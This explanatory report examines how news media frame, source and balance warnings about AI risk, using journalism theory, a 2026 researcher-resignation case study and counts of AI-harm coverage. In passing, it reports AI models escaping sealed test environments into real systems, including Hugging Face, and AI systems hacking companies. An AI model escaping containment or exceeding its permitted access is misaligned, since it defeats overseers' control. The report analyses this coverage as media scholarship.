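# How News Media Report Warnings About AI Risk: Framing, Sources and Objectivity

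## What do framing, sourcing and objectivity mean in news work?

News coverage of AI risk reports claims that artificial intelligence (AI) does or could do serious harm. Since 2023, leading researchers and heads of the companies that build AI systems have made some of these claims, the most extreme being that AI could kill everyone. Journalism scholars have concepts for describing how reporters handle such claims, and most of these concepts are decades older than the claims.

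In this report, "risk" covers three kinds of claim. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or most people, or permanently take control from them. Because this has never happened, a reporter cannot check the forecast against a record, but can check the speaker's credentials, the steps of the argument and the results of experiments on existing systems. Some speakers also give a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Misuse warnings concern people who use AI to do damage, such as breaking into a bank's network or trying to design a pathogen. These warnings are partly forecasts too, but investigators can document past attacks. Reports of present harms concern damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss or pollution, which reporters can investigate in the ordinary way, using victims' accounts, documents and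 court files.

People who worry about AI disagree over whether its present harms or the risk of extinction deserves more attention. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study of newspaper headlines, cites the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that talk of a far-off apocalypse keeps the public from scrutinising harms that AI developers cause now. Those who fear extinction answer that it would be too late to act once such a harm was on record. A reporter who writes only that "experts warn of AI dangers" hides this disagreement from readers.

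### Framing

The standard definition of framing comes from the political scientist Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to select certain parts of a situation and make them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable) than the rest, and so to favour a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in a news story contain none of them.

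To illustrate how selection alone can affect choices, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. The outcomes were identical in both versions of the question, but 72 percent chose the certain programme when told it would "save 200", and only 22 percent chose it when told that 400 would die.

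A warning about AI leaves a reporter far more room than that. In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that "we have just encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth", and that it might destroy our civilisation. Suppose three reporters write this up, with the following (invented) openings:

- *Runaway machine:* "Artificial intelligence is an alien force that could destroy civilisation, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned, as calls grow for a halt to its development."
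- *Company responsibility:* "Technology companies already under fire for biased and unreliable software face a new charge, this time from the historian Yuval Noah Harari: that their products could destroy civilisation."
- *Race:* "A stark warning about AI from the historian Yuval Noah Harari comes as American companies struggle to keep their lead over Chinese rivals."

| Entman's function | Runaway machine | Company responsibility | Race |
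|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A power that people neither understand nor control | Products released without enough care | One's own side may fall behind |
| Cause | The technology itself | Companies and their managers | Rivals who will not slow down |
| Moral judgement | Humanity is the victim, and nobody in particular is to blame | The makers must answer for what they make | Delay is irresponsible |
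| Remedy | Slow down or stop | Regulation and liability | Speed up |

All three reporters could quote Harari word for word, and a fact-checker might pass every line, but their openings leave out different things. The first mentions no company, and the third reduces the danger to an obstacle in a competition. Harari's own sentence also frames the issue before any reporter does. *An Alien in the Newsroom* reads it as saying that people "encountered" AI and did not build it, so their responsibility for it is limited. The study compares this with a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded: "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable". A reporter who uses Harari's word "alien" in a headline repeats his account of the cause along with his warning.

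Similar contests occur throughout the public argument about AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. They found people disagreeing about three questions: whether AI is designed from the top down or emerges as developers add computing power, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. The three openings above differ on the last two questions.

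Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, because people bring their own beliefs to what they read. He adds that a few opposing facts scattered through a story do not challenge its dominant frame. If the ninth paragraph of the runaway-machine story includes the accurate statement that particular companies build and sell these systems, most readers will still think of a force of nature.

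### Attention and sources

Agenda-setting is the power of news to influence which issues the public thinks about, as distinct from what it thinks of them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and compared the answers with the content of the news those voters used. Researchers have since also studied which attributes of an issue the news makes prominent, and Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) acknowledge in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brings them closer to the study of framing. The original distinction is still useful for AI, because a month of front-page stories about extinction could get people talking about it even if most of them concluded that the idea was absurd.

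Sourcing, a reporter's choice of which people and documents to rely on, heavily influences which ideas reach the front page. Scholars say that a speaker has standing when journalists treat that speaker's view as one that counts, and they usually measure standing by who gets quoted. In the best-known account of how American journalists grant standing, *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), W. Lance Bennett proposed that news professionals "index" the range of voices in their coverage to the range of views in mainstream government debate. On his account, they include a wider range of views when officials disagree and a narrower one when officials agree, whatever the public may think.

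Bennett formed the idea from reading newspapers, watching television news and studying earlier research. A breakfast with Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news, seemed to support it. American networks had covered human rights abuses in El Salvador while Congress was arguing about them. After an election there in 1984, Congress agreed on a position, and the networks almost stopped covering the story, although much in the country had not changed. When pressed on this, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

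Bennett thinks the habit can be justified. Voters elect officials, so reporters have a democratic reason to give them a privileged place, unless official debate shuts out a stable majority opinion or officials' own conduct raises doubts. The hypothesis covers only leading news organisations and everyday policy news, and it fits some subjects better than others. Its "range" of views includes only those of officials and power blocs that could affect the outcome, so one eccentric legislator does not widen it. Outsiders do get into the news, but mostly through protest or lawbreaking, which casts them in a poor light. The evening news may therefore portray a demonstrator chained to the door of an AI company much less favourably than a senator at a hearing, even if both make the same claim about extinction.

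Entman describes how reporters leave out options that no one powerful defends. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and none of them pressed for negotiation. Reporters covered only those two positions, so negotiation gained few supporters and leaders felt no pressure to take it up. The same could happen to a proposal to ban some kind of AI if officials debated only whether safety tests should be voluntary or compulsory.

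Bennett's theory is about governments, and applying it to AI means extending it to companies, which hold much of the power and technical knowledge in the field. It is at least plausible that reporters rely on these companies. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, cite research on Chinese coverage of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in which journalists relied repeatedly on technology companies and their executives. Lewis et al. argue that journalists sustain hype less by praising the technology than by failing to examine it critically and to use a wider range of sources.

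### Objectivity, and what it protects

The objectivity norm is the professional rule that reporters should separate facts from their own values, attribute claims, verify them and treat opposing sides fairly. American newspapers did not follow it for most of their history. The sociologist Michael Schudson recounts that in the 1890s a Republican paper might describe its party's rallies as "monster meetings" and not mention the Democratic ones.

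Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, considers a popular explanation for journalism's shift toward objectivity weak. According to that explanation, the telegraph rewarded terse factual prose and publishers wanted to sell papers to both parties. But in one study of Wisconsin newspapers, the share of election stories taken from the wire services rose from nothing in 1852 to 47 percent in 1880 without a fall in bias, which dropped sharply only between 1880 and 1884. Fierce partisanship also sold papers, and William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer led the market with it. Neither cause could explain why journalists turned a habit of style into a moral rule.

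Schudson dates that step to the 1920s. Editors with growing staffs needed rules to keep junior reporters in check, and reporters wanted the prestige of science and some distance from the press agents who had multiplied during the First World War. When the American Society of Newspaper Editors was founded in 1922–23, it adopted a code under which "News reports should be free from opinion or bias of any kind". The norm was partly a defence against people who supply journalists with ready-made news for their own ends. Entman doubts that this defence works well, because he thinks reporters who follow the norm's rules to the letter frequently let the most skilful media manipulators impose their frames.

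The sociologist Gaye Tuchman studied how the norm of objectivity serves reporters. *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish edition of her 1972 article, draws on her observations of the newsroom of a city daily with a circulation of about 250,000. Journalists there worked under deadlines and feared libel suits and reprimands from their superiors. To protect themselves, they followed procedures they could point to afterwards.

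Tuchman's central example is a senator who claims that the United States lags behind the Soviet Union in a type of missile. The reporter cannot check the claim before the deadline, and perhaps not ever, but it is a fact that the senator said it, even if the claim is false. To avoid a charge of favouritism, the reporter then asks the secretary of defence, who says the senator is wrong, and can go on to quote a military chief, a peace campaigner and a government spokesman. The reporter has presented all sides, but the reader has five claims and no way to choose among them. Quotation marks serve a similar purpose. When an editor at the paper thought a story about an unheated slum building might bring a lawsuit, he asked for statements from more tenants, and with enough of them the reporter could attribute the accusations to the tenants.

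Tuchman calls these procedures a "strategic ritual". They are strategic because they protect journalists from blame, and a ritual because they are only loosely connected to finding out what is true. They are still useful. Attribution tells readers who is making a claim, and the extra tenants really were evidence about the heating. The weakness is clearer with extinction warnings. A reporter cannot verify that AI could kill everyone, but can confirm in one telephone call that a prize-winning scientist said so, and in a second call can find a colleague who disagrees. A story based on those two calls is safe to publish, but whether it informs readers depends on whether the reporter also asked both scientists for their reasons.

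### When journalists think they owe balance

Reporters seek an opposing view for some claims but not others. In *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book on the press and Vietnam, the media scholar Daniel Hallin illustrated the difference with a diagram of a small circle inside a larger one. The press critic Jay Rosen explains the diagram in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, which covers things everyone supposedly agrees on. Journalists feel no need to quote an opposing view or remain detached there. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and where journalists prize balance. Outside both is the sphere of deviance, which contains views that journalists and the political mainstream think "unworthy of being heard". Reporters leave those views out or present them as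 ridiculous.

Sport is an everyday example of consensus. Schudson notes that a local paper can openly side with the home team without any reader complaining of bias.

On this model, how a reporter covers an extinction warning depends on which sphere the reporter places it in. Three reporters who have read the same research could therefore write different stories. One who considers the warning deviant writes a light piece about doomsayers, one who considers it legitimately controversial finds a critic to quote, and one who considers the danger settled writes about what governments should do. A single story can also involve more than one sphere. Almost nobody argues that AI should be unsafe, so reporters can treat safety as a shared goal while treating the chance of extinction as a dispute.

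Views cross these borders, usually without announcement. Presidential candidates can make an issue legitimate just by talking about it. Journalists can also misplace a view. Rosen argues that the American press did this before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it treated the case for war as consensus although it belonged in open debate. A newspaper columnist replied that this account of the coverage was itself flawed conventional wisdom. Hallin's diagram describes how journalists behave and doesn't test which claims the evidence supports. Critics of the press use other terms to compare coverage with the evidence. False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Weight-of-evidence reporting means telling readers where evidence and expert opinion mostly lie.

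### The neutral witness, and other roles

In journalism, a neutral witness is a reporter who tells what was seen, said or documented without taking part in the events or adopting a source's conclusion. In a 2001 essay on witnessing in the media, John Durham Peters distinguished three senses of "witness": the person who was there, the account that person gives, and the audience that takes it in. Mortensen observes in *Unintentional news icon* that people who follow events through the media also become witnesses, at second hand. All of this witnessing gets its authority from the person who was there. Jones writes in *Mediated Immediacy* that audiences trust an eyewitness because they feel that someone who was present must know what it was like.

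No one can have witnessed a future catastrophe, but a reporter can witness the warning about it, including who gave it, when, in what words and to whom. The reporter can also watch a laboratory test or read the documents behind a claim. But a scientist who predicts extinction is giving an expert judgement, and a journalist who reports it as though someone had seen it happen gives it the authority that Peters's first kind of witness earns by being present at an event.

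Even careful reporters affect what they report. For example, they create interviews by asking for them. American reporters began interviewing people in the decades after the Civil War, but according to Schudson, the Associated Press forbade its staff to write interviews as late as 1926, when critics still suspected that they were a way of inventing news. Since reporters can't avoid affecting events, neutrality means that they don't work for an outcome and don't hide how the material came about.

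Other kinds of journalism have different duties. In the 1930s, American editors began to argue that journalists should explain a complicated world as well as record it, and interpretive reporting and signed political columns flourished. Both forms still appear alongside news reports. The writer of a news analysis may draw inferences about causes and consequences but must give readers the evidence for them. A columnist may endorse a conclusion and urge people to act on it. Documentary makers often argue a case too, using editing and music, and they must represent fairly what their interviewees said. All of them must be accurate; Schudson remarks that even the partisan journalists of the nineteenth century typically rejected lying. So a columnist may write that AI will probably destroy humanity unless governments stop it, while a news reporter may write that a named researcher believes this,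 give the researcher's reasons, and say how many others in the field agree.

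## How does a warning about AI become news?

Some scientists' warnings of catastrophe lead the evening news, while others get a few paragraphs. Reporters can always confirm that a scientist made the prediction, so editors need other criteria for choosing among them. They rely partly on rough tests of what makes a story, which journalism scholars call news values. The four that matter most for AI warnings are conflict, novelty, a person at the centre, and the speaker's authority. The warnings since 2023 are useful to compare because their central claim hardly changed, while the reaction to it varied widely.

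### The warnings before September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it. Reporters had famous names, a demand and a conflict, since the laboratories had to accept the pause or refuse it. The laboratories did not pause during the six months.

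That May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google, which gave reporters a story about one eminent man breaking with his employer. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks and told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought general AI was decades away.

Weeks later, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they kept it short because they disagreed about what the threat would look like and how to stop it. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that a menu of 30 remedies "dilutes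 the message". A newspaper could print the whole warning in one paragraph, but the statement gave reporters no mechanism to investigate and no proposal to follow through a legislature. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender gave them a conflict to report. She said that AI companies were shouting about a monster to distract people from their data theft, energy use and bias.

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led work at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier, and Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the resignations that followed as an internal quarrel at one company.

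Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His letter had four footnotes and ended with a poem, and PC Gamer called it "one of the wackiest letters you'll ever read". The magazine placed the warning in what Hallin's diagram calls the sphere of deviance, where coverage focuses on how odd the messenger is.

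The last of these warnings was a letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", from employees of the leading AI companies. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* counts roughly 1,400. Both say the letter asked the US government to support or build tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Next Web specifies *automated* development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. *The Wall Street Journal*, in a text that To Vima republished, says the letter called on governments to coordinate on a way to slow development if that becomes necessary. On these accounts, the signatories wanted a way to slow development but were not yet asking for a slowdown. CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, reports a stronger demand, that the government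 regulate the technology and slow its pace.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported exclusively that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the AI industry because he feared that companies were racing to build systems they could not control. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He told the reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". The article also reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and sought a valuation of $2 trillion.

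The technology blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon published seven posts on X eighteen minutes after the article appeared. In them, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

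Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. In a second post, Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low and that he worried about systems that improve themselves.

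By the next morning the reply was part of the headline. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three researchers and told readers that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but published them anyway, arguing that members of Congress in particular needed to know what AI's creators believed. This resembles Tuchman's example of the senator and the missile, but Axios also added its own judgement that it seemed "reckless not to take them seriously", because these people see models that the public has not.

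Coxon then gave a rapid series of interviews. On Wednesday he told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). Bret Baier interviewed him on Fox News and Anderson Cooper on CNN. On Thursday he appeared on Megyn Kelly's programme and on CBS, and he also spoke to *Time* and *WIRED*. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday. Wikipedia requires significant coverage in independent, reliable sources, so one day of news had made an obscure researcher notable enough for an article.

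The interviews added detail about Coxon and his reasoning but little new evidence. He told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, that AI was safe for people to use today but could threaten humanity as it grew more powerful. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected pressure to do so later. Yet Axios called him a "whistleblower" in its headline, as did The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). The word suggests that someone has exposed hidden wrongdoing. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, who objected that Coxon had not revealed any non-public information or specific misconduct. Krietzberg was right about the label, because Coxon gave a forecast and an insider's report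 of what his colleagues believed. Readers should weigh those differently from leaked documents.

Politicians responded within two days. Rozen wrote for Reuters that their reaction was broader than it had been to earlier statements from AI company staff, and included lawmakers who seldom engage forcefully with AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed to a bipartisan bill for overseeing advanced models. Lichtenberg reports that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

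Lichtenberg also calls the American response bipartisan, and it was, though lopsidedly. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet hostile to Coxon, cites a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who answered the post by calling for regulation. Only three of them were Republicans. The outlet doesn't say who made the count.

Some of this activity began before the post. The *Journal*'s first article mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence the week before. Ashley Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a safety bill from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was already in preparation. Coxon's posts gave these politicians a moment when reporters would listen.

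Opponents spoke up too. At a defence conference on Thursday, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the alarm as a "doom loop". David Sacks, who advises the president on science and technology, wrote that Anthropic should not sell shares until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay on pacing AI development that stopped well short of calling for a halt. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reported that President Trump attacked Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation on 14 September.

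### What a view count measures

According to Lichtenberg, Sharma's resignation post got roughly 1 million views, Leike's got 6.1 million and Coxon's got over 100 million. Paddo reports that Coxon's first post had reached 169 million views by the morning of 13 September, about 28 times Leike's total. Reporters used such figures to show that Coxon's warning was different, and the size of its audience soon became news itself.

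X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen. One person can produce several views, and someone who scrolls past in half a second counts as much as someone who reads all seven posts. The presenter in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) described views correctly on 9 September, saying that people had seen the post more than 70 million times. The same day, Huamani (2026) treated views as people in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, writing for the Associated Press that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". The number of separate people must have been smaller, but nobody outside X can say by how much.

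Repost rates suggest that much of the audience had only a passing interest. Paddo recorded 164,000 reposts for Coxon, about one for every 1,000 views. Sharma's post drew about 5,000 in its first 48 hours, or one for every 200 views. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the gap is what one would expect if Sharma reached a small audience that already cared about AI safety and Coxon reached a broader public. A repost doesn't necessarily mean agreement, since people also share what they want to mock.

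View counts also can't be used to rank all the warnings. Hinton spoke through a newspaper and the 2023 signatories through a joint statement, so neither has a view count to compare with Coxon's. A view count is decent evidence of how far a post travelled on one network, but it doesn't show whether anyone came to believe the warning or whether the warning is true.

### Rival explanations

Geoff Bennett, the presenter of PBS News Hour, asked Ramkumar why Coxon's warning had attracted attention when people now hear so many. Ramkumar answered that Coxon was quitting the industry and no longer had "skin in the game", that his claims were severe, and that they followed several incidents in which AI systems had hacked other companies. Other journalists pointed to the colleagues who backed him or to public anger about data centres. Comparing his warning with earlier ones from AI company staff shows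 how hard it is to choose among these explanations.

| | Speaker had quit | Date or probability given | Senior staff agreed publicly | Most Americans opposed local data centres | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Yes | None reported | In part | No | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Yes | None reported | None reported | Opinion was turning | About 1 million |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | None reported | Yes, by signing | Yes | No comparable count |
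| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Both, counting Hubinger's reply | Yes | Yes | Over 100 million |

Coxon's resignation alone cannot explain why his warning became news, because Leike, Sharma and Hinton had also quit, and all three were more senior. The timing of his departure weakened the common charge that such warnings are marketing, since he gave up his Anthropic shares. But Ramkumar overstated this point, because Coxon told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI.

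A number and a date make a forecast easier to put in a headline, and "by the end of the decade" is near enough to worry most readers. But the number was hardly new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists earlier estimates, including Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". CNN's article got Hubinger's figure backwards, giving it as *under* 10 percent, but the story was just as alarming. Reporters were struck by who had given the number. The Next Web's first-day story, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, said the number was newsworthy, regardless of whether it was correct, because the person paid to work on the problem had stated it in his own name.

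This favours the explanation that a warning becomes news when colleagues support it. CNN reported that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger's comment, and Axios reported that the comment made the warning "vastly more explosive". According to paddo, companies had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time "the building answered". That contrast is slightly overstated, because when Leike left OpenAI, Altman publicly agreed with him that the company had a lot more to do. But Hubinger went further by conceding that his employer's technology might kill everyone.

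Hubinger also confirmed less than some readers may have supposed. Coxon had made one claim about what AI developers believe and another about what AI could do. Hubinger, as a senior developer, was an excellent witness to the first but could offer only an expert judgement on the second.

The July letter poses a problem for this explanation. More than a thousand insiders signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but it did not attract comparable attention. Perhaps a careful request for pacing tools interests people less than a sentence about everyone dying. Without an hour-by-hour record of views, it is also impossible to tell how much of the surge came before Hubinger's reply.

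Lichtenberg's main explanation is public anger over data centres, which were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. Opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, according to polls and tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity bills. People who already resented AI companies would have been readier to believe the worst of them, and politicians facing midterm elections in November had reason to pay attention. This explanation fits Sharma's failure to attract attention, since he resigned just as opinion was turning, but it fits the July letter badly, because by then the anger was well established. The anger may help explain why politicians responded at all, but it does little to explain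 why they responded to Coxon in particular.

Coxon told *WIRED* that the reason was timing, an explanation Gizmodo repeated. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of sealed test environments and into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini agrees that this gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong. Reporters could also check the break-ins, so a story that began with one did not rest on prediction alone, even though escaping a test is far less serious than extinction.

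The least flattering explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. When someone voices an alarm and others repeat it, each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and so more plausible to the next person, who repeats it in turn. Lichtenberg links this to the related information cascade, in which people see how many others have accepted a belief and rationally stop relying on their own judgement. Either can start from something trivial, such as which accounts share a post first. That would explain why Coxon's post took off when Sharma's, seven months earlier, did not.

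The beginning of such a cascade is visible here. Coxon had briefed a major newspaper in advance, and staff of three AI policy groups shared his post within 15 minutes. The Daily Wire treats this as proof of an organised operation. Paddo calls it a press embargo, an ordinary arrangement in which a source gives a reporter the story before it becomes public. Paddo's reading is likelier on the evidence so far. When Baier asked Coxon whether he had coordinated with anyone, Coxon said no. Planning could explain how the post reached its first few thousand readers much more easily than how it reached the next hundred million.

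In Kuran and Sunstein's theory, an availability cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a mistaken one, so the size of the reaction is not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong. The theory's weakness is that, after the fact, it can fit almost anything that becomes popular. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead suggested a "preference cascade", in which people voice a belief they already held privately once others have dared to. This fits the researchers who spoke up at Anthropic, though their worries were not much of a secret, since over a thousand people had signed the July letter. The availability cascade fits the wider public better, because most people had no settled view on extinction to reveal.

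Nobody can measure how much each proposed cause contributed, because only one warning spread so widely and nearly all the causes were present at once. The best guess is that the summer's break-ins and the anger over data centres prepared the audience, Hubinger's reply made the post a major news story, and repetition accounted for much of the remaining attention.

### Why the earlier warnings faded

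Vagueness does not explain why the earlier warnings faded quickly, because Coxon's was also vague and he still appeared on television. Critics mocked Sharma's letter as a "vaguepost", and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" too. Forlini complained that Coxon had supplied no emails, screenshots or examples that regulators could act on. She was wrong to say that he proposed nothing, since his sixth post proposed a temporary ban, but he did document very little.

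The earlier warnings did not become continuing stories. A forecast of extinction stays the same from week to week, and editors don't run a story again just because it is still true. They need a new event, usually an action by someone with power. Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict this, since it implies that reporters have little reason to return to a warning when officials do not argue about it. Journalists mentioned Hinton's resignation and the 22-word statement as background for years, but Congress passed no law on extinction risk and no large dispute formed over such a law.

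In September 2026, a researcher's warning about AI quickly became a political story. By Friday, Solender (2026) was covering the alarm among lawmakers in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, and the researcher was becoming background. The conflict was now between politicians, which newsrooms have long experience covering. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that on 23 September lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The same day, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans were dismissing the warnings as a money grab.

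## Which dangers do news stories stress, and how do they frame them?

Researchers who counted news stories about AI over long periods found that most report no danger, and that those that do are mostly about jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination. Someone who read about AI only during the weeks in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon's resignation was in the news might think that reporters write about little except extinction.

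### How much of the coverage concerns danger

The broadest count covers English-language news from 27 countries. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) began with 1.2 million online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained at least one of 41 keywords, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" or "driverless car". They kept only articles from national news outlets that the ratings website Media Bias/Fact Check had placed on a left–right scale, and downloaded those still online and not paywalled. This left 42,853 articles, 43 percent of them American.

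The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad, and then to write a one-sentence summary of every harm or risk it found in them. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles, about 38 percent of the AI coverage. The researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, starting from an existing list of risks and adding categories as they went, and had the model sort the rest. They reported results only for the six broad categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases they had identified by hand.

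| Category | Typical content | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, unstable markets, election fakery | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
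| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article could report several harms. Existential risks came fifth of the six, in about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of the AI articles in the sample. Economic harms alone appeared in 25.3 percent of the articles that reported a harm.

Existential risk's small share is better supported than its rank among the categories. The ranking leaves out six other broad categories because the model sorted them badly, and at least two of those, failures of AI governance and false information from AI systems, were more common than existential risk in the hand-sorted sample. The 7.2 percent may also be somewhat too high, since the model put roughly 48 summaries from that sample in the existential category, where the researchers had put 38. The published instructions to the model also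 define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and a lack of fairness, which looks like a mistake. The model still found 95 percent of the researchers' existential cases, so it probably relied on the category's name. None of these errors is large enough to bring the share close to a majority.

Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news is more concerned with tangible, present risks than with what public figures say about superintelligence. Their data support only part of this conclusion, because the categories separate harms by kind and do not record whether a harm has happened yet. An article counts as societal if it predicts that AI will take over most jobs, or that people will lose control of a financial system too complex to understand. Extinction was a small part of the coverage, but much of the rest may also have been prediction.

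Existential risk had its largest share in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and its smallest in Africa, where outlets gave more attention to societal risks than outlets in any other region did. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent against 6.8) and largely ignored environmental harm. The sample includes nothing from Latin America and nothing in languages other than English. *From industry hype to emerging criticism* (2026) fills a little of that gap with nearly 7,000 articles that four Chilean newspapers published between 2008 and 2023.

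### Different countries, different victims

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, looked more closely at how six countries compare, using English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the same period and news database as in the larger study, so the second count does not independently confirm the first. But they took their categories from a different source, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o identified these categories much more accurately, scoring 0.90, compared with 0.60 in the larger study, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scale combines the share of cases a model finds with how often it is right.

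About 40 percent of the 31,252 articles reported a harm, and outlets in different countries emphasised different harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles that reported a harm and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Malicious use, which includes fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks, was most common in Australia and Britain (about 38 percent) and least common in the United States (31.1 percent). The share covering discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5 percent in India to 25.9 percent in Israel.

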